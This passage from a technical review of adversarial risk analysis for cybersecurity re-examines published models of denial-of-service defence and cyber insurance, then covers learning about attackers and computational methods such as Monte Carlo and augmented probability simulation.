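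The larger choices are clearer. Going from 5 to 10 gbps of filtering is worth about €450,000 in the published model, and 1,000 draws are plenty to show it. They also show the firewall's value to an insured firm, about €4,800 a year after its price. The anti-fire system is worth about €5,000 a year to an insured firm, but the standard error for that comparison is about €3,200 because large fires are so costly. The preprint's third-best combination leaves out the anti-fire system and scores only 0.0005 below the best. Based on a hand calculation, the gap should be more than twice that.

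Two of the published follow-up results have the same problem. Rios Insua and colleagues report that the anti-fire system stops being worthwhile when the annual fire rate falls below 0.0088, but the threshold calculated by hand is about 0.005. With the €8,000 budget, replacing the firewall with an anti-fire system would leave the firm about €200 a year better off, a difference too small to establish with 20,000 draws.

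The results support buying a firewall, an anti-fire system and fire insurance. A small firm doesn't need to distinguish between options that differ by €100, so it can choose the insurance policy on other grounds, such as how quickly the insurer pays.

### What insurance does to the portfolio

Insurance and protection are partly substitutes. Without insurance, the anti-fire system saves the firm €32,500 a year. With a policy that pays 80% of the damage, it saves the firm only €6,500, and the insurer saves the rest. The system still saves the firm €1,500 more than it costs, but a control with the same effect that cost €10,000 would be worth buying only without insurance.

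An insurer can correct for this by charging well-protected firms less. In this case, the discount is far too small. The anti-fire system reduces the insurer's expected payments from about €44,500 to €18,600 a year, but reduces the comprehensive premium only from €700 to €500. The premiums are also implausibly low, because the insurer would lose about €18,000 a year on a firm that follows the recommendation. All the best combinations include insurance, but this result depends on the low premiums.

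*A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021) studies policies whose premium depends on past claims. It warns that if the premium is too low, the customer will rely on insurance and adopt no protection. Rajala found something similar when he adapted the case to a water utility. His policies pay for damage from the attack itself, and the best one covers 90% of it for €600. The utility should buy 1,000 gbps of filtering and no insurance if it has no budget limit, but the €600 policy and no filtering if its limit is €4,800. This advice is good at those prices, but an insurer who expected attacks would not offer the policies so cheaply.

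Another problem is that Rios Insua and colleagues describe the firm as risk-averse, but the Defender's utility function makes it risk-seeking. They asked the company about intermediate losses and concluded that a certain loss of €2.66 million has a utility of 0.5. The firm is therefore indifferent between losing €2.66 million for certain and a coin toss between losing nothing and losing €7 million. The coin toss costs €3.5 million on average, so a risk-averse firm would pay more than that to avoid it.

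This matters most for insurance, because a risk-seeking firm will not pay the full expected value of a policy. With an anti-fire system, fire cover is worth at most about €16,600 a year to this firm, while the insurer would expect to pay out €18,600. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest using the model to find the highest price the firm would pay for cyber insurance, but this utility function would make that price too low.

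It doesn't change the recommended controls, which leave the firm with fairly small losses, and a cautious firm would have even more reason to buy them. An analyst who reuses the case can fix the problem with the function

u(c) = (e − exp(c/7,000,000))/(e − 1)

which also runs from 1 to 0, but falls faster as losses grow. Rajala uses the original function with an adjustable coefficient, which he describes as a measure of risk aversion. Raising the coefficient actually makes his Defender keener to gamble, so his test, which varies it from 0.1 to 30, doesn't show what a cautious utility would buy.

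### Attack sizes since the case was written

Rios Insua and colleagues based their attack sizes on reports from 2016 and 2017, when the average attack was about 1 gbps and lasted four hours, with peaks of 10 gbps. They assumed that the competitor would hire a professional service capable of about 5 gbps. Writing in July 2026, Rajala cites two industry reports on 2025. The average attack was 2.69 gbps and lasted 29 minutes in one report, and was 23 gbps and lasted less than 15 minutes in the other. He adds that a few attacks of more than 1,000 gbps pull the average up.

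Under the original distribution, only about one attack in 700,000 would reach 23 gbps, so it doesn't fit these figures. Raising its average would not help much, because a single bell-shaped curve can't describe many small attacks and a few very large ones. A mixture would fit better, with one component for ordinary attacks and another for the largest. The Defender would then have to judge how likely this competitor is to hire one of the largest attacks, which she can't infer from the average attack on the internet.

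The shorter durations matter as much as the sizes. At €10,200 an hour, a 29-minute outage costs the firm about €4,900 instead of €40,600. Rajala also reports that a botnet now costs €7 to €20 an hour, down from €33 in the original case, and he uses €480 a day. Since the expected penalty is €4,860 per attack, a risk-neutral competitor would lose about €400 each time, even against a firm with no filtering. If the competitor attacked anyway, 30 successful attacks would cost the firm about €150,000, so filtering would still be valuable if the firm thought a campaign was likely.

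That figure assumes that 30 short outages cost the same as one long outage of the same total length. Customers may forgive a few half-hour interruptions but leave after a day without access to their documents, or they may leave because the site keeps failing. The Defender needs to estimate how her own customers would respond, because this determines both her loss and the competitor's gain.

She would also need to re-estimate the competitor's beliefs separately from her own. In Rajala's model, the Defender expects attacks of about 40 gbps, while the attacker expects them to average about 8.5 gbps. Rajala gives no reason for this gap, which makes the attacker much too pessimistic about beating a 10 gbps plan.

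The analysis gave a zero probability of attack on a firm with 1,000 gbps of filtering only because no simulated attack could exceed that capacity. Attacks of that size now happen, so the chance of success is no longer zero. The forecast for that plan has to depend on the competitor's costs, his fear of detection and his access to a botnet that large.

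## Several attackers, and learning from observed attacks

Being unsure who the Attacker is differs from facing several attackers. In the earlier example of one team guarding two systems, the Defender faced either a data thief or a vandal, so she expected to lose 31 if she kept the team on the database 75% of the time. If both exist, she loses 25 to one and 45 to the other, or 70 in total.

### Separate forecasts and independence

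With several attackers, the Defender needs a probability for each combination of their actions. Banks and colleagues point out that the number of combinations makes this expensive. For example, five attackers with four possible actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, multiply separate forecasts when the Defender believes that her opponents act independently given the situation they are in:

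p_D(a₁, a₂|d) = p_D(a₁|d) × p_D(a₂|d)

She then runs the usual simulation once for each attacker, and needs only 20 probabilities for each defence.

If every breach does its own damage and she is risk-neutral, she can simply add up the expected losses, whether or not the attackers act independently. Independence matters when the losses overlap. Suppose two attackers threaten the asset from the one-asset problem, each with a gain anywhere from 0 to 400. The table shows her expected loss if she leaves it undefended:

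| | Gains are independent | Both have the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach costs 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Only the first breach costs 200 | 160 | 132 |

The second row might describe a firm whose customer records can become public only once. In that case, a defence that costs 140 and deters both attackers is worth buying if the attackers' gains are independent, but not if their gains are the same.

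Attackers' decisions often have a common cause, such as the market price of stolen data or a newly discovered weakness in popular software. The Defender can include this by drawing the common cause once in each round of the simulation and everything else separately for each attacker. Multiplying the forecasts for the attackers is reasonable within a round, but not after averaging over rounds. Multiplying is also wrong if the attackers cooperate, for instance if one breaks in and sells the access to another.

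### When a defence moves the attack elsewhere

In this example there is again one Attacker, but the firm has a second asset, also undefended. It matches the first except that he gains only half as much from it. If he can attack only one, he prefers the first as long as that one is undefended.

If the defender protects only the first asset, the attacker prefers the second, and attacks it if his gain from the first would have been above 250. The probability of this is 0.375, so she still expects to lose 0.375 × 0.8 × 200 = 60. The defence saves her 50, compared with 110 if the first asset were her only one, so she should not buy it at a price of 100. Defending both would cost 200, more than the 110 she expects to lose with no defence.

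The answer changes if the Attacker can attack both assets. He then decides on each separately, and defending the first does not affect whether he attacks the second. The Defender's expected loss is 170 with no defence and 160 with the first asset defended, so she should defend it. To judge how far a defence will move attacks elsewhere, she therefore has to consider the assets together and ask whether he has the staff and time to attack both.

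### Attackers who reason to different depths

DuBois, Peper and Albert (2023), in *Interdicting Attack Plans with Boundedly Rational Players and Multiple Attackers*, study displacement between routes to the same target. They represent an attack as a path through a graph, in which each step has a probability of success. A control lowers the success probability of one or more steps. The Defender chooses controls within a budget, and the attackers cannot see her choice.

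The attackers differ in how many steps of level-k reasoning they use. A level-0 attacker takes the easiest-looking step at each point and ignores the possibility of controls. A level-1 attacker finds the best complete path through an undefended system, and a level-2 attacker finds the best path past the controls that a level-1 Defender would choose. The Defender plans for a weighted mixture of attackers from all the levels below hers, rather than assuming that they are all exactly one level below.

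In their small example, attackers want to steal a server. The left route succeeds with probability 0.09 and the right route with probability 0.102, and the Defender can afford one of three controls:

- If all the attackers take the right route, she should protect that route, which cuts their chance of success to 0.074.
- If a quarter of them expect this and take the left route, she should buy a control that gives some protection on both.
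- If half take the left route, she should protect the left route, and the average chance of success is 0.069. Protecting the right route would leave it at 0.082.

(The published table puts the level-3 attacker on the right route, but he expects a control there. The paper's next step correctly puts him on the left.)

DuBois and colleagues then generated a larger network at random, with ten controls of which the Defender could choose four. Her best choice depended on how deeply she thought the attackers reason:

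| Attackers she plans for | Controls chosen |
|---|---|
| Level 0, or levels 0 and 1 | 2, 3, 4, 10 |
| Up to level 2 or 3 | 2, 4, 5, 10 |
| Up to level 4 or 5 | 2, 4, 5, 9 |
| Up to level 6 or 7 | 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| Up to level 8 or 9 | 3, 4, 5, 9 |

The first row comes from a simpler model with only non-strategic attackers. The second row is probably the most relevant, since people rarely reason beyond level 2 or 3. It differs from the first by a single control. Knowing that controls 1, 6, 7 and 8 are never worth choosing may be more useful to a firm than the exact ranking of the others.

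Across 100 random networks, attacks succeeded less often on average when the Defender planned for more sophisticated attackers. In individual networks, however, this sometimes made attacks succeed more often. Misjudging the attackers' levels of reasoning in either direction made attacks more successful, and underestimating them was slightly worse. The simulated attackers follow the rules the Defender's model assumes, so these tests measure the effect of misjudging those levels and are not evidence that real attackers reason this way.

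A bigger limitation is that every attacker in the model attacks. The Defender fixes each one's share of the attacks beforehand, and controls change only the route. The model therefore leaves out deterrence, which provided most of the value of defence in the one-asset problem. An analyst could add deterrence by giving each attacker a cost and a gain, and letting him choose not to attack when even his best route isn't worth the cost.

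### Counting past actions

A firm that has been attacked before can use its own records. The simplest method is the Dirichlet-multinomial model, which Banks and colleagues suggest for an opponent who doesn't reason about the Defender. She gives each possible action a prior weight α, counts how often he has taken it, x, and forecasts action *i* with probability

(α_i + x_i) / Σ_j (α_j + x_j)

Suppose that over ten months a competitor flooded the firm's website seven times, sent phishing emails twice and did nothing once. With prior weights of 1, the forecast probabilities are 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13, or about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. The prior weights act like imaginary past observations, so a Defender who trusts her prior opinion should use larger ones. With weights of 10, the same record would give 0.43, 0.30 and 0.28.

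The formula can forecast next month if nothing changes, but the Defender usually wants a forecast to help her decide whether to change something. If she buys traffic filtering, the formula still gives a 62% chance of a flood, because its counts record how the Attacker behaved when the website had no filtering.

This can reverse the advice. Suppose she estimated the 0.6875 chance of an attack on the undefended asset by counting attacks, and used the same figure for the defended one. She would expect to lose 100 + 0.6875 × 40 = 127.5 with the defence and 110 without it, so she would reject the defence. But no Attacker with a gain below 500 would attack the defended asset, so she would lose only 100 with the defence.

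Gallego and colleagues describe how to keep separate counts for each situation, which here would mean for each defence. This is a good way to use records from defences the firm has tried. For a defence it has never tried, the counts are all zero, so the forecast is just the prior, here one-third for each action.

They also use a forget factor for opponents who change. Before adding each new observation, the Defender multiplies all her weights by a number λ between 0 and 1, so she relies mainly on the last 1/(1 − λ) observations. If the competitor sends phishing emails in each of the five months after she buys filtering, ordinary counting gives phishing and flooding the same probability, 0.44. With λ = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.57 for phishing and 0.34 for flooding. Forgetting corrects her forecast faster, but only after she has bought the defence.

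An Attacker who knows that the Defender is counting attacks can also mislead her, for example by launching low-effort attacks on one system so that she moves her analysts away from another. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies how a player can deceive opponents who learn from such counts.

### Updating beliefs about the Attacker

The Defender can instead treat an attack as evidence about the Attacker's utilities and beliefs. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her probability for each possible Attacker by the chance that he would have done what she saw, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

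In the one-asset problem, if she sees him attack the undefended asset, she rules out every gain below the threshold of 125, and her distribution changes from uniform on 0 to 400 to uniform on 125 to 400. If he looks at the asset and leaves it alone, the distribution becomes uniform on 0 to 125.

The Defender can easily do this in the Monte Carlo simulation by discarding the draws that don't fit the new evidence, although Wang and Neil argue that the Monte Carlo approach to ARA cannot take in evidence as it arrives. The five gains drawn earlier were 310, 90, 205, 380 and 120. After an attack on the undefended asset, she keeps 310, 205 and 380 and reruns the analysis with those.

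The new distribution gives a forecast for every defence, which the counts do not. The Attacker would certainly attack the asset again if it were undefended, and would still stay away if it were defended, so the most the Defender should pay for the defence rises from 110 to 160.

A single observation has moved the forecast for the undefended asset from 0.69 to 1, which seems too much. This happens because the model assumes that the Attacker's gain never changes and that he always takes his best option. If the Defender allows for other kinds of Attacker, she learns more gradually, but the result depends on which kinds she includes. In the earlier mixture of a risk-neutral maximiser, a prospect-theory Attacker and an automated campaign that hits half of all firms, only the campaign can explain an attack on the *defended* asset. After such an attack, she should stop paying for the defence, because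 she expects to lose 120 with it and 80 without. But perhaps the Attacker is a maximiser whose gain is above 500, which her range excluded. He would attack either way, and she should keep the defence, since she would lose 140 with it and 160 without. When something happens that had almost no chance under her model, she should check what the model left out before she acts on the updated probabilities.

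The Defender can also learn little from an attack about why the Attacker made it. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, study attackers who alter the data that a machine-learning model receives. They prove that, for linear models, an observed attack doesn't determine the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective, even if the Defender already knows two of the three. Their method finds an attacker who would have behaved in the same way. Defences designed against this attacker achieved about 90–100% of the improvement possible if the Defender knew the real one.

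That result is encouraging if the Defender expects more attacks of the same sort, but less so if she is about to change what the Attacker responds to. Attackers with gains of 200 and 600 would both attack the undefended asset, so seeing a hundred such attacks would not help her tell them apart. Only the Attacker with a gain of 600 would attack the defended asset, because his expected gain there, 120, is more than his cost.

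### When the next attacker is someone else

All this assumes that the same person decides each time. If each attack comes from a different person, learning one attacker's gain doesn't reveal the next one's. If the Defender were sure that gains in the population were uniform from 0 to 400, the next person would attack the undefended asset with probability 0.6875, whatever the last one did.

More realistically, the Defender is unsure about the population of attackers, and each decision is one observation of it. Suppose she gives a weight of 11 to attacking and 5 to staying away, which matches her forecast of 0.6875 for an attack. After one attack, the forecast rises to 12/17, or about 0.71. At a price of 120, she should buy the defence only if the forecast is above 0.75. She should therefore buy it if she will face the same Attacker again, but not if the next one is a stranger. If she can't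 tell, she should buy it when she thinks there is more than a 15% chance that it will be the same person, so evidence about the attacker's identity is valuable.

Learning about a population also requires knowing who didn't attack. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026), players learn the distribution of types because everyone sees the types after each round. A firm sees only the attacks it detects, not the criminals who looked at its defences and left. It can still estimate the number of attacks per year under its current defence, but when it considers a new defence it has the same problem as with counts.

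A Defender who faces a changing set of attackers also cannot safely adopt whatever policy has worked best so far. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a six-round cycle of attacks by two types of attacker in which this rule fails. Two of the Defender's policies stay almost level in total payoff, and her shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Unrelated criminals are unlikely to produce this worst case by accident.

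### A week of attacks

Wang and Neil's dynamic examples concern a firm that takes 1,000 online orders a day. On Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the Defender chooses 0, 12 or 24 hours of protection a day against floods of traffic. On Tuesday and Thursday, the Attacker sees her latest choice and attacks for 0, 12 or 24 hours. Each choice lasts until the next day, and protection and attacks both cost £500 an hour. An attack that lasts longer than the protection disrupts up to 100 orders a day, each worth £300 to both sides.

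On Monday, the best plan is 12 hours of protection, then 12, then none, with no attacks expected. It costs £18,000, all for protection. The Attacker stays away because he expects the Defender to respond. A 24-hour attack on Tuesday would bring him £15,000 and cost him £12,000, but it would cost him another £12,000 on Wednesday, when she would have switched to full protection.

When the Defender can see the attacks, the Attacker launches a 24-hour attack on Tuesday anyway. She adds this attack to the model, solves it again for the rest of the week, and moves to 24 hours of protection on Wednesday. He then attacks for 12 hours on Thursday, and she chooses 12 hours of protection on Friday.

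In the other version she sees only whether an attack succeeded. No attack succeeds on Tuesday, so she stays at 12 hours on Wednesday. Thursday's attack succeeds, so she moves to 24 hours on Friday. (One sentence in the paper gives 12 hours for Friday, but the decision tree and the summary give 24.) Knowing whether an attack succeeded is almost as useful here as seeing it, because only a 24-hour attack can beat 12 hours of protection. If attacks could be of any length, she would learn much less from a success.

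In both examples, the Defender updates her knowledge of events but not her beliefs about the Attacker. Under her model, Tuesday's 24-hour attack was a mistake that would lose him £9,000. Perhaps each disrupted order is worth more than £480 to him, or perhaps he didn't expect her to respond. The algorithm leaves his payoffs unchanged and forecasts no attack on Thursday. That forecast is reasonable if he wants to disrupt orders, since full protection leaves him almost nothing to gain. But he attacks again, which suggests that he wants something else or can't see the protection. If the firm ran the same model the following Monday, it would start with the beliefs that had failed twice.

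### Learning how an opponent thinks

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* updates beliefs about the opponent himself. A traveller crosses a road network, incurring a cost for each road and collecting a payoff at each new junction. At each turn, her opponent can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%. A Type 0 opponent cuts the largest payoff. A Type 1 opponent expects her to avoid that junction, so he usually cuts the second largest.

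The defender never sees what the attacker does, only a payoff that may be lower than she expected. After each move, she calculates the probability γ that he is Type 0, given that payoff. Her belief about his type is a beta distribution, and she adds γ to the Type 0 parameter and 1 − γ to the other. If she starts with both parameters at 1 and finds γ = 0.7, her probability that he is Type 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.57. She learns far more slowly than in the one-asset problem because a low payoff could also be bad luck.

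The simulations used 100 random networks on a six-by-six grid. In one run, the traveller earned 56.56 points with no opponent, 29.63 when she ignored an opponent who was there, and 41.24 when she allowed for him. On average, she gained about 5 points by allowing for a real opponent and lost nearly as much by allowing for one who didn't exist. On these figures, she should allow for an opponent only if she thinks he is at least about as likely to exist as not. Results varied a lot between runs with the same settings, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

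The experiment compares travellers who allow for an opponent with travellers who don't, so it doesn't show how much of the 5 points comes from learning the opponent's type and how much from expecting sabotage. The real opponent is also always one of the two types that the first group considers.

Gallego and colleagues tested this kind of learning over many more rounds, in a game where the decision-maker chose between two boxes 5,000 times. Her opponent tracked her past choices, then put a reward of 50 in the box he thought she was less likely to open and a penalty of 50 in the other. She averaged about −20 a round when she ignored him, about 0 when she counted his actions with a forget factor, and about 40 when she modelled him as a learner.

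In a further test, a level-3 decision-maker beat a level-2 opponent but did badly against a level-1 opponent because she overestimated him. Assigning a probability to each level and updating it solved the problem. DuBois and colleagues found that overestimating attackers does little harm, but their Defender always plans for a mixture of levels, while the level-3 decision-maker prepared for only one. A firm that sees a few attacks a year can't learn an opponent's level over thousands of rounds, so it probably has to rely on a mixture too.

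## Computing the answer when there are many options

The Monte Carlo loop solves the Attacker's problem many times for every defence, so the work grows quickly with the number of options. In Rios Insua and colleagues' example, the firm had 160 combinations of controls and insurance, and the competitor could launch anything from 0 to 30 attacks. With 1,000 simulated competitors per combination, a program that treats every combination separately must estimate 160 × 1,000 × 31 = 4.96 million expected utilities for the competitor. Each estimate is an average over simulated outcomes, such as the hours of downtime. With 1,000 outcomes per estimate, the program draws about 5 billion outcomes before it computes the firm's own losses.

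Ekin and colleagues give a general formula for the number of draws:

|D| × [J × (|A| × Q + 2) + 2P]

Here |D| and |A| are the numbers of defences and attacks, and J is the number of simulated Attackers per defence. Q is the number of outcomes sampled to estimate each of the Attacker's expected utilities, and P is the number sampled for each of the Defender's. Nearly all the computation comes from |D| × J × |A| × Q. An analyst can't avoid much of it by making Q very small, because the Attacker has to compare his options, and a noisy estimate can make the wrong one look best.

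### Doing less work with the same model

Most of the 5 billion draws are unnecessary. The competitor sees only the traffic filtering, and his gains and losses don't depend on the firewall, the anti-fire system or the insurance. The firm therefore needs only five forecasts, one for each level of filtering, and can reuse them across all 160 combinations. The five forecasts take 155 million draws in total. In general, the Defender needs a separate forecast only for each setting of the controls that the Attacker can see and that matter to him. In Rajala's nursing home, for instance, the Attacker sees the multi-factor authentication and the level of endpoint detection, so 36 portfolios need only six forecasts.

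Reusing simulated attacks also reduces computation. A program that simulates each campaign length separately draws 0 + 1 + … + 30 = 465 attacks to get one outcome for every length. It could instead simulate one campaign of 30 attacks and keep a running total, which gives an outcome for every length from 30 draws. This also makes the comparison fairer, because the options share the same random draws.

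It is better to calculate the expected effect of a rare event than to simulate it. A risk-neutral competitor facing 10 gbps of filtering should stay away only because of the 0.2% chance of detection and its large penalty. But 13.5% of the time, a run of 1,000 simulated outcomes contains no detection. The attack then seems to earn him about €400, and the program records an attack he would not make. Using the expected penalty of €4,860 instead of simulating detection removes this error. For a competitor who likes risk, the program can calculate his expected utility with and without detection and weight the two by 0.002 and 0.998.

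El-Amine warns of the opposite error, in which noise makes the simulated Attacker choose a poor attack, so the Defender's options look better than they are. Which error occurs depends on the problem. If the Attacker's best choice is not to attack, noise can only add attacks to the forecast.

### When the Defender has to divide resources among targets

The number of defences grows fastest when each one is a way of dividing resources. El-Amine studies a commander who splits her forces among several battlefields in steps of 10%. Her opponent sees the split and then divides his own forces, and she is unsure how much he values each battlefield. The last column counts the calculations for a full solution that uses 10ⁿ simulated opponents and 10ⁿ points to average over outcomes, where n is the number of battlefields:

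| Battlefields | Ways to divide the forces | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 66 | 4.4 billion |
| 4 | 286 | 8.2 trillion |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 quadrillion |

Most of this growth comes from the 10ⁿ terms, which are sample sizes the analyst chooses. The standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate depends on the number of draws and the spread of the results, not directly on how many quantities are uncertain. With 1,000 opponents and 1,000 outcomes throughout, five battlefields would take about a trillion calculations, 10,000 times fewer.

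The program can also compute this example faster, because each side's utility is a sum over battlefields. It can calculate the result for each battlefield and each pair of force levels once, then store these 5 × 11 × 11 = 605 numbers in a table. The opponent's expected utility is then a weighted sum of five entries. El-Amine used similar algebra for a benchmark, but it still took 43 days with five battlefields because the program solved a separate optimisation problem for each of about 100 million combinations of a defence and a simulated opponent. Adding up table entries instead would probably take less than an hour.

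Many problems have no such shortcut, for example when losing two systems together is much worse than losing each alone. El-Amine's own algorithm is meant for these. It gives every defence a few draws, then spends the rest of the budget on the defences that are hardest to tell apart from the current leader. The number of draws for a defence is proportional to

(σ/gap)²

where σ is the standard deviation of its results and the gap is how far its average is behind the leader's. If two defences are equally noisy and are 2 and 10 units behind, the closer one gets 25 times as many draws. The algorithm uses the same rule to find the opponent's best reply, and repeats the whole search until one defence has won often enough.

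With five battlefields, this took 44 hours. With three, it took 24 minutes, compared with 9 for the benchmark. In 18 runs with four battlefields, the algorithm always found the best defence, although a single search did so only 76% of the time. In 30 more runs with other inputs, its worst choice achieved 95.6% of the best possible utility.

El-Amine also compared the new algorithm with the greedy search that Banks, Rios and Rios Insua had used for a railway operator facing pickpockets and fare evaders. A greedy search starts from a random defence, changes one element at a time, keeps any improvement, and restarts from a different defence when no single change helps. With four battlefields, both methods found the best defence, but the greedy search took 56 hours and the new algorithm took about 5.

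A Defender rarely needs to know that her choice is exactly the best. In one of El-Amine's runs, the lower bound on the probability of having found the best defence was −66%, which is uninformative. When El-Amine counted a defence as good enough if its score was within 5% of the leader's, as a share of the range from worst to best score, the lower bound on the probability of having found a good enough defence was 94%.

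### Sampling the decision itself

Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation estimates the value of every option and then compares them. Augmented probability simulation treats the decision as a random variable and samples it along with the other random variables. Statisticians introduced the method in 1999 for problems with a single decision-maker, and Ekin and colleagues adapted it to games.

The program samples defences, attacks and outcomes together from a distribution proportional to the Defender's utility times the probabilities:

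π_D(d, a, s) ∝ u_D(d, a, s) × p_D(s|d, a) × p_D(a|d)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Adding up over attacks and outcomes leaves a distribution over defences alone, and the probability of each defence is then proportional to its expected utility ψ_D(d). The best defence is therefore the mode, the one that comes up most often. The utilities must be positive, so the analyst may first have to add a constant to them.

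To sample from this distribution, the program takes these steps:

1. Start with any defence, an attack drawn from the forecast for that defence, and an outcome.
2. Propose a different defence at random.
3. Draw an attack from the forecast for the proposed defence, and an outcome from the Defender's own beliefs.
4. If the new utility is higher than the current one, move to the new defence. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the new utility divided by the current one.
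5. Record the current defence and go back to step 2. At the end, discard the early records and count the rest.

This is a version of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. In the one-asset problem, with a gain anywhere from 0 to 400, suppose we add 300 to the Defender's utilities. Defending then has a certain utility of 200. If the program is at "defend", it may propose "don't defend". If the draw has no attack, the new utility is 300 and the program moves. If the draw has a breach, the new utility is 100 and the program moves with probability one half.

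In step 3, the program draws an attack from the forecast by running the same kind of simulation on the Attacker's problem. It draws one utility function and one set of beliefs for him, then samples attacks and outcomes in proportion to his utility times his probabilities. The attack sampled most often is one draw from the forecast. When there are only a few defences, Ekin and colleagues suggest estimating the forecast for each one first and sampling from those estimates.

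They prove that the mode converges to the best defence as the number of samples grows, provided the utilities and probabilities are positive and a few technical conditions hold. The proof doesn't establish how many samples a given problem needs, which can be many when the options have similar expected utilities. In the one-asset example, the expected utilities are 200 and 190, so the program spends 51.3% of its time on defending and 48.7% on not defending. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 6,000 independent samples, and more in practice because successive samples are not independent. If the analyst had added a constant of 1,000 instead of 300, it would take about 128,000 independent samples, so the constant should be no larger than necessary.

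Ekin and colleagues raise the distribution over defences to a power H, which sharpens its peak. For each proposal, the program draws H attacks and H outcomes and multiplies the H utility ratios. With H = 20, it would spend 74% of its time on defending. They describe the extra computation as small, but each proposal needs H times as many draws. A large H can also leave the program stuck on a defence that happened to draw very favourable outcomes, because few proposals can beat them. They reduce this risk by raising H gradually.

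### How much faster it is

Ekin and colleagues timed both methods on a game in which each side chooses what proportion of its resources to invest in defending or attacking a server. They increased the number of samples until 90% of repeated runs found the best choice. The draws in the table follow from their sample sizes:

| Options per side | Method | Draws of outcomes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
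| 11 | Monte Carlo | 23,000 | 0.007 seconds |
| 11 | Augmented simulation | Up to 76,000 | 0.24 seconds |
| 101 | Monte Carlo | 73 million | 13.5 seconds |
| 101 | Augmented simulation | Up to 2.8 million | 2.5 seconds |

With steps of 0.001, Monte Carlo gave no stable answer even with 10 million draws for each defence. However, the expected utility in this game is nearly flat around the best choice, so a Defender who picked a neighbouring value would do almost as well.

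Ekin and colleagues' formula for the computation that augmented simulation requires, N × (2M + 5) + 2M + 4, depends on the lengths of the Defender's and Attacker's simulations, N and M, but not directly on the number of options. However, the simulations have to be longer when there are more options. In the timing test, the draws for the Defender's part rose from 54,000 to 1.8 million as the options rose from 11 to 101. The test assumed that the Defender knew the Attacker's utilities and beliefs, so it doesn't show how much time the method saves in a full adversarial risk analysis.

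Their version of the denial-of-service case has 40 levels of filtering. The plans from 15 gbps upwards differ only in price, and the prices are tiny compared with the €7 million range of the firm's utility function, so the program had to use a large H to single out 15 gbps. An analyst could identify that plan faster by comparing prices.

### Do the answers hold when the Attacker's inputs change?

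Ekin and colleagues also used their example with ten security protocols to compare how stable the two kinds of answer are. In the game with a known Attacker, the best choice was level 8, but it often stopped being the best when they varied the Attacker slightly. The best achievable expected utility changed a lot in about a third of the versions they tried. In the worst case, staying with level 8 gave the firm an expected utility 42.5% below the best achievable.

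Level 9, the answer from adversarial risk analysis, remained best in a test that made the Defender much less certain of the Attacker's beliefs about his chances, raising the variances more than fiftyfold.

The first test is harder to pass than the second. It changes the Attacker himself and solves the game again for each version, whereas the second changes only the width of one distribution, and the recommendation already averages over many Attackers. In the example, the answer barely depends on that width because level 9 costs only €50,000 more than level 8 and is the better choice whenever the chance of an attack at level 8 is above about 3%. By a rough calculation, the wider distribution lowers that chance from about 40% to about 13%. The second test leaves the distribution of the Attacker's appetite for risk unchanged. If the Defender were confident that he had little appetite for risk,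 the chance could fall below 3% and level 8 would be best again.

### Games with several rounds

Longer games take much more computation because each later decision depends on what has happened so far. Wang and Neil's example of a week of attacks has five decisions with three options each, so the last decision needs a table with 3⁵ = 243 entries. With 14 decisions, it would need nearly 4.8 million.

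*Adversarial risk analysis for bi-agent influence diagrams* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and Cano, 2019) gives a general procedure for problems in which both sides make several decisions, some of them simultaneously. Augmented simulation can also solve these problems, including when the options are continuous. With two rounds of simultaneous moves, the program samples second defences for each first defence, together with the attacks and outcomes of both rounds. The mode of the sampled second defences is the best one for that first defence. Another simulation then finds the best first defence. The Attacker's problem needs the same two simulations for each draw of his utilities and beliefs. A game with n rounds needs n kinds of simulation for each side.

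The estimated best defence again converges to the true one as the samples grow, provided that utilities are positive and continuous, the options form a closed and bounded set, and the program can propose any of them. Researchers have applied this approach to a simplified case of foreign disinformation.

In the simplest version, the second defence depends only on the first. If a firm sees the result of the first attack before it responds, it needs a separate simulation for each result, which brings back some of the growth in computation. Because the moves are simultaneous, the Defender must still specify a distribution for what the Attacker expects her to do, and a faster algorithm does not remove that requirement.

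### Bayesian networks instead of simulation

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table, so software can calculate averages by adding up products instead of drawing random cases. A hybrid Bayesian network also includes continuous quantities, such as the strength of an attack, which the software divides into intervals.

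Wang and Neil use a commercial program, AgenaRisk, to carry out backward induction. They find the Attacker's best attack against each defence, set its probability to 1 in the attack node's table, and then solve the Defender's problem. The decisions must be discrete, with a finite list of options for each.

This method has no random noise, so rare events, such as a detection with a probability of 0.2%, don't disappear from the calculation by luck. But Wang and Neil's version averages away the Defender's uncertainty about the Attacker.

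An analyst can keep that uncertainty by adding a node for the Attacker's type. The Attacker knows his type when he decides, but she does not. In the one-asset problem, she could divide his possible gains into ten equal ranges and use their midpoints, 20, 60, 100, ..., 380. Seven of the ten are above the threshold of 125, so the forecast is 0.7, compared with the exact 0.6875. With 100 ranges it is 0.69. This works well for one or two uncertain inputs, but five inputs with ten values each would make 100,000 types, so Monte Carlo simulation would probably be easier.

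### Choosing a method

| Problem | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A few options, with one or two uncertain inputs | Exact sums over a list of Attacker types, in a spreadsheet or a Bayesian network |
| Up to a few hundred portfolios, with few controls that the Attacker can see | Monte Carlo simulation, with one forecast for each visible setting |
| Thousands of separate options whose effects interact | Monte Carlo simulation that gives more draws to the leading options |
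| Continuous options, or too many to list | Monte Carlo simulation on a coarse grid, then augmented simulation around the best points |
| Several rounds with a few options in each | A Bayesian network with a node for the Attacker's type |
| Several rounds with continuous options | Augmented simulation, round by round |

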